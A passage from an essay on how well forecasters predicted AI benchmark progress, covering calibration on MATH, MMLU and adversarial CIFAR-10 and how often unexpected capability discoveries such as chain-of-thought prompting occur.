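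People also remember the forecasts that failed most dramatically. They often bring up MATH, but few mention adversarial CIFAR-10, where progress was slower than forecasters in the same contest expected. Even if forecasters' 90% ranges were perfectly calibrated, about 4 of the tournament's 38 results should have fallen outside them, and an article covering only those 4 could still be alarming.

Contests with questions set in advance help correct for this. In Steinhardt's contest, two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the ranges were well judged and the questions independent, two or more misses would happen only about 5% of the time. But the questions weren't independent, because better language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the two misses are weaker evidence that the ranges were badly judged. Forecasters in the tournament also tended to underestimate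 language models, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. The survey on 2025 found no such tendency for test scores, so forecasters may since have corrected much of the error.

A list of famous cases probably exaggerates how often leaps occur. Contest questions probably understate it, because they are set in advance and leave out every ability nobody thought to ask about.

Forecasters could partly account for discoveries missing from their lists by predicting how often they will turn up. If few-shot learning and chain-of-thought prompting were the only two such discoveries from 2020 to late 2026, and they came at random, the chance of another in any given year would be about 25%. That estimate is based on two cases chosen for their importance, and it leaves out discoveries that companies kept to themselves. Not every discovery would cause a leap, either. Chain-of-thought prompting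 helped at once, but the much larger gains came years later, when developers trained models to reason.
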